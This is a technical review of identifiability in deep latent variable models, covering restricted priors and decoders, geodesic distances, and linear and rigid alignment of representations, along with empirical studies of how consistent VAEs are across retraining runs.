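This protection is weaker in practice because the theorem compares only models whose distributions are exactly equal. A large ReLU network can approximate a curved decoder as closely as we like with many small flat pieces, so a model with badly distorted latents can fit almost as well as the original. Kivva and colleagues leave open how much data is enough to bring the best-fitting model reliably close to the truth.

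### From an affine map to a permutation

The individual dimensions are also fixed if the latents are independent within each cluster and there are two clusters whose ratio of variances is different for every latent.

To see why, let $A$ be the matrix of the affine map between two solutions. If the two clusters have covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ in one solution and $\tilde\Sigma_1$ and $\tilde\Sigma_2$ in the other, then $\tilde\Sigma_j = A\Sigma_jA^\top$, and so

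$$\tilde\Sigma_2\tilde\Sigma_1^{-1} = A\,\big(\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{-1}\big)A^{-1}.$$

Independence makes all four covariance matrices diagonal, so $\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{-1}$ has the variance ratios on its diagonal. If these ratios are all different, the equation holds only when $A$ has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column. The two solutions are then the same up to permutation, sign, scale and offset.

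For the white squares, two clusters with the variances of batches 0 and 1 would be enough, because the variance ratios differ between position (4) and size (1). Two clusters are enough for any number of latents, far fewer than the labels an iVAE needs, because the piecewise affine decoder already rules out nonlinear maps.

### Learned clusters instead of labels

VaDE (variational deep embedding), which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a practical relative of this model. It generates a data point by choosing a cluster $u = j$ with probability $\lambda_j$, drawing $z$ from that cluster's Gaussian and decoding it. Training fits the clusters together with the networks. By Bayes' rule, a latent vector belongs to cluster $j$ with probability

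$$p(u = j\,|\,z) = \frac{\lambda_j\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}{\sum_{l} \lambda_l\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_l, \Sigma_l)}.$$

With two equally likely clusters of variance 1 centred at −2 and 2, a point at $z = 0.5$ belongs to the right-hand cluster with probability 0.88.

The cluster has the same role as the label in an iVAE, but the model has to infer it. Unlike labels, clusters can be numbered differently in each run, so after retraining a researcher must match the clusters as well as the dimensions. The clusters may also reflect a different grouping from the one the researcher cares about, such as colour instead of shape.

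Learned clusters can also collapse. In the example from the paper on posterior collapse, a fully flexible decoder bends one Gaussian into two separate clusters. Kivva and colleagues' theorem shows that injective piecewise affine models with the same data distribution must have the same number of distinct clusters, so a one-cluster model of this kind can't exactly match a two-cluster one. A large ReLU network could still come close to the collapsed solution.

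Kivva and colleagues extend their result to datasets with several groupings at once, such as colour and shape. Under additional conditions, the data determine how many groupings there are, how many values each has, and how they depend on each other. One condition is that the latents affected by one grouping are not a subset of those affected by another.

They also tested the theory on 50 simulated models small enough to search exhaustively, each with two or three clusters and a decoder with one hidden layer. The true parameters gave the unique best likelihood in every model, including some that broke the injectivity assumption. This supports the theorem about optimal solutions but doesn't show whether ordinary VAE training finds them.

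### Sparse decoding

Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, limit how many latents each observed variable depends on. A film belongs to only a few genres, for example, and a gene takes part in only a few biological processes. In their sparse VAE, each observed feature $j$ has its own weight vector $w_j$, and

$$x_j = f(w_j \odot z)_j + \text{noise},$$

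where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. A zero in $w_j$ disconnects the feature from that latent, and a prior on the weights pushes most of them towards zero.

The theorem assumes that each latent has at least two anchor features, which depend on that latent alone and through the same function. In text, an anchor could be a word that occurs with only one topic. Rotating the latents would make each anchor depend on several of them, violating the assumption.

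If the anchors are known, any two optimal solutions match up to an invertible function of each latent. A second theorem shows that, under further assumptions, unknown anchors can be identified from the covariances of the data, though the order of the latents is then arbitrary too. This works because two anchors of the same latent carry the same signal with separate noise, so their covariance equals the variance of the signal. The latents may be correlated.

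In one simulation, two latents with a correlation of 0.6 generated seven features. Three features depended only on the first latent, three only on the second, and one on both. The sparse VAE, given five latents, switched off three and recovered the two true ones, while a plain VAE recovered the second fairly well but not the first. The features that depended on a single latent were different functions of that latent, such as $z_1$ and $2z_1$, so the data didn't strictly satisfy the anchor assumption, and the method evidently tolerates some departure from it.

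Sparse decoding suits data in which each feature keeps its meaning from one data point to the next, as a gene does but a pixel in a photograph usually doesn't. The white squares have no anchors, because whether a pixel is white depends on both the square's position and its size. Training is also slower, because each step runs the decoder once for every feature of a data point instead of once for the whole data point.

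### Decoders that never merge latent vectors

To prevent posterior collapse, Wang and colleagues designed a VAE whose decoder is injective whatever its weights. They built the decoder from Brenier maps, which are gradients of convex functions. The gradient of a strictly convex function is different at every point. In one dimension, this is because the derivative always increases.

A network computes a convex function if the weights between its hidden layers are non-negative and its activations are convex and never decrease. The gradient of that function serves as the Brenier map. The decoder applies one Brenier map to the latent vector, pads the result with zeros to match the dimension of the data, and applies a second map.

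Different latent vectors therefore always give different distributions over the data, so the exact posterior can't equal the prior. Despite the restriction, the model can produce any data distribution that an ordinary VAE can. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, a mixture version had much more informative latents and a higher likelihood on test images than its ordinary counterpart. Training takes more computation because it requires gradients of gradients.

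A latent can still become nearly useless if its effect on the output is small compared with the noise. The encoder's approximate posterior can also collapse when the exact posterior doesn't.

Preventing collapse does not make runs agree. A linear Brenier map multiplies by a symmetric positive definite matrix. If the decoder is a single map of this kind, rotating the latents before decoding always gives a decoder outside the model, but if it is a composition of two, the rotated decoder is sometimes allowed. Suppose two standard Gaussian latents generate two observed variables whose noiseless standard deviations are 10 and 1. One run can use the decoder $D = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$, and another can use $DR$, where $R$ is a rotation by 45 degrees. The eigenvalues of $DR$ are about 6.2 and 1.6, and any matrix with distinct positive eigenvalues is a product of two symmetric positive definite matrices,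 so two linear Brenier maps can represent $DR$. Both runs produce the same data distribution, but their latent axes are 45 degrees apart.

According to Kivva and colleagues, Wang and colleagues' method identifies the distribution of the latents but not the decoder, and consistency between runs requires both. Wang and colleagues also note that the model as a whole may remain unidentifiable.

### Layers of binary latents

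*Deep Discrete Encoders* (Lee and Gu, 2025) replaces continuous latents with several layers of binary ones. The model draws the top layer first. Each latent in the next layer then switches on with a probability given by a logistic function of a weighted sum of the latents above it. The lowest latent layer generates the data in the same way, and the data can be binary, counts or continuous.

Requiring latents to be binary rules out most rotations, since turning (1, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.41), which isn't binary. But a run could still replace latents $a$ and $b$ with $a$ and "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is on", which are also binary and carry the same information. The theorem excludes such recodings by requiring each latent to have at least two pure children, which are variables in the layer below that depend on that latent alone. The remaining variables in that layer must distinguish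 every pair of on–off patterns of the latents, and a third pure child for each latent is enough for this.

If the number of latents in each layer is known, the model is unique up to the order of the latents within each layer. A sign convention prevents "on" and "off" from swapping. A weaker version of the theorem doesn't require pure children, but its guarantee can fail on a set of parameter values with zero volume.

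The proof works upwards from the data. Once the data have determined the distribution of the lowest latent layer, the proof treats that layer as data for the one above. In practice, errors accumulate from layer to layer. In a simulation with five latent layers and 16,000 samples, Lee and Gu's estimates of which variables were connected were 100% accurate between the data and the lowest latent layer, then 98%, 92%, 74% and 64% accurate for successively higher layers. A label on a latent far from the data is therefore less reliable than a label on one close to it, even though the theorem covers both.

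Training could end in any of very many local optima, so the starting values are computed from the data instead of drawn at random. This also removes one source of disagreement between runs, whether or not the model is identifiable.

They applied the model to 5,883 newsgroup posts, with eight latents in the lower layer and two in the upper. No two lower-layer latents shared any of their fifteen most representative words, and topics such as sports and cars were easy to recognise. This is evidence that the latents are interpretable, but not that they recur when the model is retrained.

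### An unrestricted prior with many observed variables

Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, a paper from November 2026, let the prior be almost any distribution. They study $p$ yes-or-no variables with

$$P(X_j = 1\,|\,z) = s(\beta_j + \alpha_j^\top z),$$

where $s$ is an S-shaped function such as the logistic. This corresponds to a VAE for binary data whose decoder has no hidden layers, so the result doesn't cover deep decoders.

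Exact identifiability fails for almost every setting of the weights, because a change in the prior can offset any sufficiently small change in the weights. Six yes-or-no variables have 64 possible patterns, so only 63 free probabilities, which are too few to determine an unrestricted distribution. Fixing any finite number of the prior's moments, including its mean and variance, doesn't help.

However, the range of equally good weights shrinks quickly as the number of variables grows. Cui and Xu standardise the latents to mean 0 and variance 1 with no correlations, and align the two solutions by a rotation. The remaining difference between their weights is then at most

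$$C \exp\{-c(\log p)^2\},$$

which eventually falls below any fixed power of $1/p$. Each extra variable is another measurement of the same latent vector, so with many variables the vector is almost observed. The ambiguity in the prior itself shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p}$.

The constants $C$ and $c$ are unspecified, so the bound can't be computed for a particular dataset. In simulations with one latent and six variables, the weights could grow or shrink together by only about one part in $10^{34}$ without changing the data distribution. The ambiguity was larger with three latents.

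The theorem assumes bounded weights, a prior without heavy tails, and latents that affect the observed variables broadly. The number of latents also needs to be known, because a model with an additional, very weak latent can have exactly the same data distribution as a model without it. The rotation remains undetermined, so single dimensions have no fixed meaning. Assuming independent, non-Gaussian latents could remove this ambiguity, as in linear ICA.

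### Which assumptions can be checked

The table lists what may still differ between optimal solutions and what a researcher can check after training.

| Restriction | Remaining differences | Can single dimensions keep labels? | What a researcher can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, continuous and injective piecewise affine decoder | Affine map | No | Injectivity, from the widths and weights of a leaky ReLU decoder |
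| The same, with independent latents in each cluster and two clusters with distinct variance ratios | Order, sign, scale and offset | Yes | Variance ratios, from the learned prior |
| Sparse decoding with two anchors per latent | Order and an invertible function of each latent | Yes | Candidate anchors, from the learned weights |
| Decoder built from Brenier maps | Can include rotations | No | Nothing to check: the decoder is injective by design |
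| Layers of binary latents with pure children | Order within each layer | Yes | Pure children, from the learned connections |
| Unrestricted prior, many yes-or-no variables | Rotation and a small error that shrinks with more variables | No | How broadly each latent acts, from the learned weights |

These checks apply only to the trained model, so they can't show that its latents are the true factors. A sparse VAE may learn two anchors for a latent because its prior favours zeros, even if the real process has no anchors.

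Consistency between runs requires less, since the trained models only need to satisfy the conditions and define the same distribution over the data. Similar likelihoods on held-out data don't prove that the distributions are equal. Real data rarely come from exactly the assumed model, so two runs may learn different approximations that fit equally well, and none of these uniqueness theorems applies in that case.

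## Weaker guarantees: stable distances and nearly identical representations

Most of the theorems about restricted priors and decoders are meant to identify the latent coordinates themselves. One kind of weaker guarantee is that certain relations between latent vectors, such as the distance between the vectors for two images, are the same in every run. The other is that the coordinates are identified to within a small error.

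### Measuring distance through the decoder

Many people who use latent variable models never label individual dimensions. A biologist who models gene activity in single cells may only want to know which cell types lie close together. Even the distances between cell types can change when the model is retrained. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained two models from scratch on gene activity in cells from the neocortex. Both models found similar clusters, but the average Euclidean distances between cell types changed significantly between runs.

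Syrota and colleagues propose measuring distance through the decoder instead. They decode every point on a curve between two latent vectors and measure the length of the decoded curve in the units of the data. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest such curve.

Suppose a set of images shows a white square 4 pixels wide on a black background, with white as 1 and black as 0, and only the square's position varies. Sliding the square by one pixel changes eight pixel values, so neighbouring images are $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$ apart. Sliding it 20 pixels, one at a time, traces a curve of length 56.6. The direct distance between the first and last images is only 5.66, the same as for squares 4 pixels apart. The length along the curve grows with every step, but the direct distance stops growing once the squares no longer overlap.

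### Why the coordinates cancel

Let runs A and B have decoders $f_a$ and $f_b$ and the same distribution over the data. The map

$$T = f_b^{-1} \circ f_a$$

takes run A's latent vector for an image to run B's, so $f_b(T(z)) = f_a(z)$. A curve $\gamma$ in run A's latent space corresponds to the curve $T(\gamma)$ in run B's. Decoding the second curve gives $f_b(T(\gamma)) = f_a(\gamma)$, which is the first curve decoded. The lengths are therefore equal, and since $T$ is invertible, the shortest lengths are equal too.

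Angles and volumes need the same argument for small steps. Let $J_a(z)$ be the matrix of derivatives of $f_a$ at $z$. A small step $v$ moves the output by $J_a v$, which has squared length $v^\top G_a v$ with $G_a = J_a^\top J_a$. This matrix is the pullback metric. The chain rule gives $J_a(z) = J_b(T(z))\,J_T(z)$, and so

$$G_a(z) = J_T(z)^\top\, G_b(T(z))\, J_T(z).$$

In run B, the step $v$ becomes $J_T v$, and run B's metric gives it the same length. The inner product of two steps is also the same in both runs, so angles, volumes and curvature are too.

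Geodesic distance stays the same under the map from the earlier example, which rotates each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. That map moved two latent vectors from 1 apart to 2.24 apart. If run A's decoder preserves distances, the geodesic distance between them in run A is 1. The matching curve in run B is a piece of a spiral with length 2.57 in run B's coordinates, but it decodes to the same images, so the geodesic distance in run B is also 1.

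The theorem has four conditions:

- The latent space is closed and bounded. In practice one can restrict a trained model to a bounded region.
- The decoder is smooth and injective.
- The matrix of derivatives has full column rank, so every small step in latent space changes the output.
- All decoders in the model class have the same range.

Normalizing flows and diffusion models satisfy these conditions, according to Syrota and colleagues, but an ordinary VAE may not be injective. The method needs no labels and no change to training.

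The method needs a way to measure distance in the data, and its results depend on that choice. If a biologist records one gene on a different scale, the distances between cells change in every run. The method also leaves the axes arbitrary, so researchers can't use it to label a single dimension or test whether two latents are independent.

Plain Euclidean distances in latent space can be identifiable only if the decoder's range is flat, meaning it has zero curvature, as a sheet of paper does even when rolled up. Syrota and colleagues conclude that one must choose between flat decoders, whose distances take little compute, and curved decoders, whose distances take much more. With a curved decoder, each geodesic distance requires its own optimisation, in which they adjust a smooth curve between the two points to minimise an energy that favours short curves.

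### Thirty retrainings

To test the theory, they trained 30 models with different seeds on each of two datasets and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in every model. For each pair they computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across models divided by the mean.

The first model had two latents and an injective decoder, and was trained on three classes of MNIST handwritten digits. The second was an ordinary convolutional VAE with 64 latents, trained on CelebA face photographs. They checked that its decoder's derivatives had full rank but ignored injectivity. In both cases the geodesic distances varied less than the Euclidean ones, with t-statistics of −8.64 for MNIST and −22.33 for CelebA.

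The paper's p-values of 1.00 look odd because its null hypothesis is its own claim, that geodesic distances vary less. A p-value of 1.00 means only that the data don't contradict that claim. The t-statistics are better evidence, although they assume the 100 pairs are independent when all of them share the same 30 models.

Averaging may also explain some of the gain in stability. Each model had an ensemble of eight decoders, and the geodesics averaged over them, whereas Euclidean distances in latent space don't involve the decoder at all. The paper uses the gene data only as an example of the problem, so how much geodesic distances would help there remains open.

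### The last layer, up to a linear map

Classifiers and language models output probabilities instead of reconstructions. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) shows that when two such models output the same probabilities, their last-layer representations differ only by a linear map. The result covers a large family of models for text, images and audio, in which the score for an output $y$ is $f(x)^\top g(y)$.

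The proof is short. Choose a reference output $y_0$. The denominators of the two probabilities cancel in their ratio, which leaves

$$\log \frac{p(y|x)}{p(y_0|x)} = f(x)^\top \big[g(y) - g(y_0)\big].$$

If the representation has $D$ dimensions, choose $D$ further outputs and collect the differences in brackets as the columns of a matrix $L$. Do the same for a second run to get $L'$. Equal probabilities in both runs imply $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, and therefore

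$$f(x) = (L^\top)^{-1} L'^\top f'(x).$$

The matrix is the same for every input, as identifiability requires.

$L$ must be invertible, which requires at least $D + 1$ outputs. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible output tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so it has more than enough outputs. A classifier with ten classes can meet the condition only if its representation has at most nine dimensions.

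Nelson and colleagues add a condition under which all optimal solutions give equal probabilities. Every input must have a single best-fitting distribution, and the network must be able to produce it. They argue that language models meet this condition if every token has some chance of coming next and the network is flexible enough.

### Probabilities that are close but not equal

The proof uses log-probabilities, and large changes in some of them barely affect the training loss. Suppose one run gives a word a probability of $10^{-10}$ and another gives it $10^{-5}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the runs rises by only about 0.00001 nats, but the log-probability differs by 11.5, and the representations have to account for that difference.

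Nielsen and colleagues exploit this gap in their proof, which the two four-class classifiers illustrated. In a simulation, they lengthened the output vectors $g(y)$ while keeping two unrelated representations fixed:

| Length of output vectors | KL divergence between the models | Mean canonical correlation of the representations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

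The divergence almost vanishes, while the best linear alignment still finds nothing in common.

The dissimilar CIFAR-10 networks from the same paper had two-dimensional representations. In one run the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. The divergence between the two runs was about 1.1 nats, almost as large as the losses, so their probabilities were not nearly equal. Two dimensions are an extreme case, because ten clusters arranged around a circle have only two neighbours each.

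Nielsen and colleagues then construct a distance between models that does limit how much their representations can differ. It standardises the log-probabilities and measures how much the differences between the two models vary across inputs and across outputs, so an improbable output counts as much as a probable one. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, then after a suitable linear map of each representation, their dissimilarity is at most $2D\epsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1.

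The bound is uninformative unless $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2D)$, which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.00065 for 768, the width of a small language model. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55. On simulated data, wider networks had more similar representations and smaller distances, even where the bound was too loose to explain the similarity.

### Inner layers, up to a rigid motion

Interpretability researchers often study layers in the middle of a network, which affect the output through further nonlinear layers. Nelson and colleagues prove a theorem for such layers. They split the network into $f$, which maps the input to the layer of interest, and $g$, which maps that layer to the output. In an autoencoder, $f$ is the encoder and $g$ is the decoder.

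The theorem assumes that all optimal solutions compute the same outputs $g(f(x))$. An autoencoder trained on squared error meets this condition, even if it reconstructs badly, as long as it is flexible enough to compute the best possible output. That output is unique because it is the average of all data points consistent with the network's input.

The main assumption concerns distances. The map $g$ is locally bi-Lipschitz with constant $1 + L$ if, for any two nearby representations $z$ and $z'$,

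$$\frac{1}{1+L}\,\|z - z'\| \;\le\; \|g(z) - g(z')\| \;\le\; (1+L)\,\|z - z'\|.$$

With $L = 0$, the map preserves distances locally. A natural decoder for the squares can fail to do this. Moving a 4-pixel-wide square by one pixel changes the image by 2.83, but moving a 16-pixel-wide square by one pixel changes it by 5.66. If position is a latent dimension, the decoder stretches it twice as much for the wider squares.

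The theorem also requires $g$ to be smooth and injective, and the representations to fill a convex region, with no gaps or dents. Any two optimal runs then agree up to a rigid motion (a rotation, possibly with a reflection and a shift) and an error of at most

$$\epsilon = c_D \sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest distance between two representations and $c_D$ depends only on the number of dimensions.

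The proof starts from the same map between runs as the geodesic argument:

1. Since the outputs are equal, $T = g'^{-1} \circ g$ takes run A's representation of each input to run B's.
2. Both $g$ and the inverse of $g'$ change small distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$, so $T$ changes them by at most $(1+L)^2$. Convexity extends this to large distances, because the straight line between two representations never leaves the region.
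3. No distance therefore changes by more than $(2L + L^2)\Delta$.
4. A theorem from geometry states that a map which almost preserves distances on a bounded set lies close to one that preserves them exactly. Maps of the latter kind are rigid motions.

Syrota and colleagues allow the decoder to distort distances and correct for the distortion when measuring them. Nelson and colleagues assume that the decoder distorts distances very little, so ordinary Euclidean distances between representations are nearly the same in every run.

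The error shrinks to zero as the distortion $L$ does, but the constant $c_D$ is large. In three dimensions, it is about 18.8, so the bound falls below the diameter of the whole representation only if $g$ distorts distances by less than about 0.14% ($L < 0.0014$). The constant grows with the number of dimensions, so the theorem can hardly ever guarantee a useful level of agreement in a real network.

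### From a rigid motion to single dimensions

Nelson and colleagues remove the remaining rotation with two standard operations, which they apply to each run separately.

Whitening rescales the representation along its principal directions until every direction has variance 1 and no two dimensions correlate. If the representations from two runs differ by a linear map, then after whitening they still differ by some matrix $U$. Both now have identity covariance, so $UU^\top = I$ and $U$ can only rotate and reflect. Whitening removes the stretching and shearing that linear identifiability allows.

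ICA then chooses the rotation whose axes make the data look least Gaussian, as measured by a score called a contrast function. A common contrast is kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian variable and 1.8 for an evenly spread one. Suppose that position and size are independent and evenly spread. After a 45-degree rotation, each axis holds an equal mixture of the two, with a kurtosis of 2.4, which is closer to the Gaussian value. ICA therefore recovers the original axes from any starting rotation. Renumbering the axes or flipping their signs doesn't affect the score, so ICA determines them only up to a signed permutation.

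Two runs can agree even if the dimensions aren't truly independent. The contrast only needs one clear optimum, apart from signed permutations, and it has none when the data form a Gaussian cloud.

If the runs agreed up to a linear map with error $\epsilon$ before both steps, they agree afterwards up to a signed permutation with error $K\epsilon + K'\epsilon^2$. The constants $K$ and $K'$ are large if the optimum of the contrast is nearly flat, or if some direction had very little variance before whitening, because whitening magnifies the noise in that direction.

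### Pairs of trained networks

Nelson and colleagues first tested the role of distortion on pairs of small autoencoders trained on MNIST with two latent dimensions. The weight matrices were orthogonal, so only the activation function could distort distances. This function multiplied negative inputs by a leak $\alpha$, which limits the distortion of the three-layer decoder to a factor of $1/\alpha^3$. The limit is 1.4 for a leak of 0.9 and 8 for a leak of 0.5, and there is no limit for a leak of 0.

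They trained 60 pairs and discarded 11 with poor reconstructions. The less the decoder distorted distances, the smaller the error after the best rigid alignment, and this error approached zero for the least distorting decoders. These decoders also reconstructed the images worse, so in this experiment greater consistency came with worse reconstruction. Separate models for each digit showed the same pattern, which suggests that rearranged clusters, as in the CIFAR-10 classifiers, were not the main source of disagreement.

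They then compared published models: two runs of the language model Pythia-160M, two pairs of masked autoencoders (which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image), and two runs of the image classifier ResNet-18. The models in one of the masked-autoencoder pairs differ in size. The table gives the average distance between matching representations as a fraction of the largest distance between any two representations.

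| Pair | Signed permutation | Rigid | Linear | ICA | Share of rigid gain that ICA recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 | 40% |

The rigid and linear columns use maps fitted to both runs together. ICA is fitted to each run separately, and only the final step, which matches dimensions, uses both runs. The last column is the drop in error from permutation to ICA, divided by the drop from permutation to rigid alignment. For Pythia, this is 0.017 divided by 0.069.

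Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment of Pythia as excellent, as Roeder and colleagues' theorem predicts. The numbers seem to support a weaker conclusion. An exact theorem predicts zero error, and the error here is 0.131 of the diameter, which is not obviously small. The table has no baseline, such as the error from using the average representation for every input.

The theorem about inner layers predicts that the masked autoencoders' representations agree across runs up to a rigid motion, but a linear map left only a third to a half as much error as a rigid motion did. These runs evidently differ by a good deal of stretching or shearing as well as rotation. Some of the linear map's advantage may come from overfitting, because it has more freedom and all the scores are in-sample.

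*Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives stronger evidence for rotations in Pythia. It applies a sparse autoencoder trained on one seed's activations to another seed's activations. The reconstructions were worse than predicting the average activation. After a single rotation of the activation space, the reconstruction scores on Pythia rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 without retraining.

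The ICA column matters most for labels on single dimensions. ICA reduced the error in every pair, but only from 0.219 to 0.202 in Pythia. Like the MCC, this average can hide a mixture of good and bad matches.

### The distortion bound in large networks

Nelson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the bi-Lipschitz assumption is hard to test. The theorem depends on the worst distortion anywhere in the representation, but sampling points gives only a lower bound on that distortion. For the pretrained models, they tested the theorem's consequence, agreement between runs, rather than the assumption itself.

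Their indirect argument is that common training techniques, including weight decay, normalisation and residual connections, push networks towards dynamical isometry, where the singular values of the network's matrix of derivatives are all close to 1 and the network roughly preserves the length of small steps. They prove that singular values between $1 - \delta$ and $1 + \delta$ give a bi-Lipschitz constant of $(1+\delta)/(1-\delta)$. Even a network with all its singular values between 0.9 and 1.1, which would be remarkably well behaved, has a constant of 1.22, and in three dimensions the bound on the error is then 13 times the diameter of the representation.

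Language models raise two further problems. First, there are only finitely many texts up to a given length, so their representations are separate points and can't fill a convex region. Second, the theorem requires outputs that are the same in every run. Nelson and colleagues use the last-layer representation as the output, but this representation is fixed only up to a linear map, and any stretching in that map adds to the distortion. One could use log-probabilities instead, but then the distortion bound has to cover the final layer too.

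### True factors: rendered scenes and cell images

With stronger assumptions, the same reasoning shows that ICA on an autoencoder's latents approximately recovers the true factors. The assumptions are that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that they generate the data through a map that barely distorts distances, and that the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on four image datasets with known factors, such as the colour and position of objects. They trained plain autoencoders, varied only the weight decay, and applied ICA to the latents. The table shows modularity, which measures how far each latent encodes only one factor:

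| Model | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Autoencoder with discrete latents (QLAE) | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

ICA greatly improved the autoencoder on the three rendered datasets but made almost no difference on MPI3D, which contains photographs of a real robot arm. On average, the autoencoder with ICA also did better than the β-VAE, a VAE with a heavier penalty on encoding information. The paper describes its results as state of the art, but its appendix includes models with discrete latents that score higher on all four datasets.

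The researchers used the true factors to choose each model's settings, which is impossible when the factors are unknown. They also skipped whitening, because the autoencoders had twice as many latents as factors and whitening would have magnified the noise in the unused latents. The theorem about whitening and ICA therefore doesn't strictly apply. Joshi and colleagues warn more generally that standard scores of this kind reflect identifiability only under specific conditions on the data and the encoder.

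The last experiment used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. Biologists switch off a gene in some cells and look for a visible effect, but images from different plates also differ for technical reasons. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers to tell altered cells from unaltered ones and tested them on plates not used in training. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random altered sample above a random unaltered one. This probability averaged 0.690 over six genes with the original representation, 0.717 after whitening, and 0.733 after whitening and ICA.

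As a control, a random rotation of the whitened representation gave 0.703. Rotation doesn't change the information in a representation, but these classifiers were built from decision trees, which split on one dimension at a time and so benefit from well-chosen axes. ICA's higher score of 0.733 therefore suggests that its axes separate the biological effect from other variation better than random axes do. These results come from one trained network, so they don't show whether a second run of OpenPhenom would yield the same axes.

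## What happens when deep generative models are retrained

Several VAE variants aim to learn disentangled latents. Papers used to support these variants with scores on datasets whose true factors are known. Locatello and colleagues checked how much those scores depend on the random seed. They trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of six variants, six regularization strengths, seven datasets and 50 seeds. All the models had ten latents and the same architecture. The researchers then scored each model on six measures of how well it had recovered the known factors.

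On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and Locatello and colleagues attribute the other 41% to the seed. A good run with a badly chosen strength often beat a bad run with a well-chosen one.

These scores compare a model with the true factors, not with another run, so they are only indirect evidence about consistency. Two runs that matched up to a signed permutation would get practically the same score, because the order and signs of the latents don't affect it. So if scores vary with the seed, the runs learned different representations. But equal scores don't show that the runs agree, because runs that mix the factors in different ways can score equally badly.

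The same applies to a smaller study, *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025). It uses DCI, a score between 0 and 1 that is high when each latent helps predict only one factor. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, the score of a β-VAE ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 across seeds, so those runs certainly differed. Plain VAEs and two other variants had much steadier scores, but steady scores alone don't show that their runs agreed.

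Locatello and colleagues found no way to pick the best of many training runs without knowing the true factors, since neither reconstruction error nor the evidence lower bound reliably identified the good runs. They also tried choosing the method and regularization strength on data with known factors. With a new seed but the same dataset and score, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time. With a different dataset and score, this fell to 54.9%, little better than chance.

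### Ten seeds in each of 24 settings

Willetts and Paige compared runs with each other directly. They trained iVAEs, which receive class labels, VaDEs, which learn clusters instead, and plain VAEs, which have neither. The images were MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN house numbers. The networks were fully connected, convolutional or (except on MNIST) residual, with 50, 90 or 200 latents. These combinations of dataset, network and latent count give 24 settings, each with ten seeds. They did not tune the architectures, because they wanted to know how consistent ordinary models are.

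The paper reports 480 trained models in total. Ten seeds in each of 24 settings make 240 models per family, so 480 would cover only two of the three families, and all three would need 720. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but its appendix lists results for all three families in every setting.

The table averages those results over datasets and architectures. Each number is an MCC over all latents, without affine alignment. The last column gives an upper bound on the average MCC between uncorrelated latents of equal variance and a uniformly random rotation of them.

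| Latents | iVAE | VaDE | Plain VAE | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 90 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Scores for individual settings ranged from 0.36 (fully connected iVAEs on CIFAR-10) to 0.84 (convolutional iVAEs on MNIST), both with 200 latents. The average score falls as the number of latents grows, probably because some of the extra latents hold only noise, as Willetts and Paige expected.

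They compared the families with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which pairs the two families' results in each setting and ranks the differences by size:

| Comparison | p-value | Settings in which the first family scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| iVAE and VaDE | 0.422 | 16 of 24 |
| iVAE and plain VAE | 0.029 | 20 of 24 |
| VaDE and plain VAE | 0.039 | 16 of 24 |

The overall average consistency of iVAEs and VaDEs differs by less than 0.001, although the p-value of 0.422 doesn't prove that they are equally consistent. In individual settings the gap was as large as 0.16, with VaDE ahead in that case. Both families were more consistent than the plain VAE, by an amount that Willetts and Paige call "likely not operationally significant". The median advantage of an iVAE over a plain VAE was about 0.016, which supports their assessment.

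After affine alignment, fully connected VaDEs scored higher than iVAEs, and the other architectures showed little difference.

### Forty-five pairs or fifty-five

Willetts and Paige say that ten restarts give 55 pairs of seeds, but ten runs have only 45 distinct pairs (10 × 9 / 2). Pairing each run with itself as well would give 55 (10 × 11 / 2). They don't say that they include these self-comparisons, but this is the most natural explanation for the number.

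A run has an MCC of 1 with itself, so including ten self-comparisons would raise every average. If $M$ is the reported MCC, the average over the 45 genuine pairs would be

$$m = \frac{55M - 10}{45}.$$

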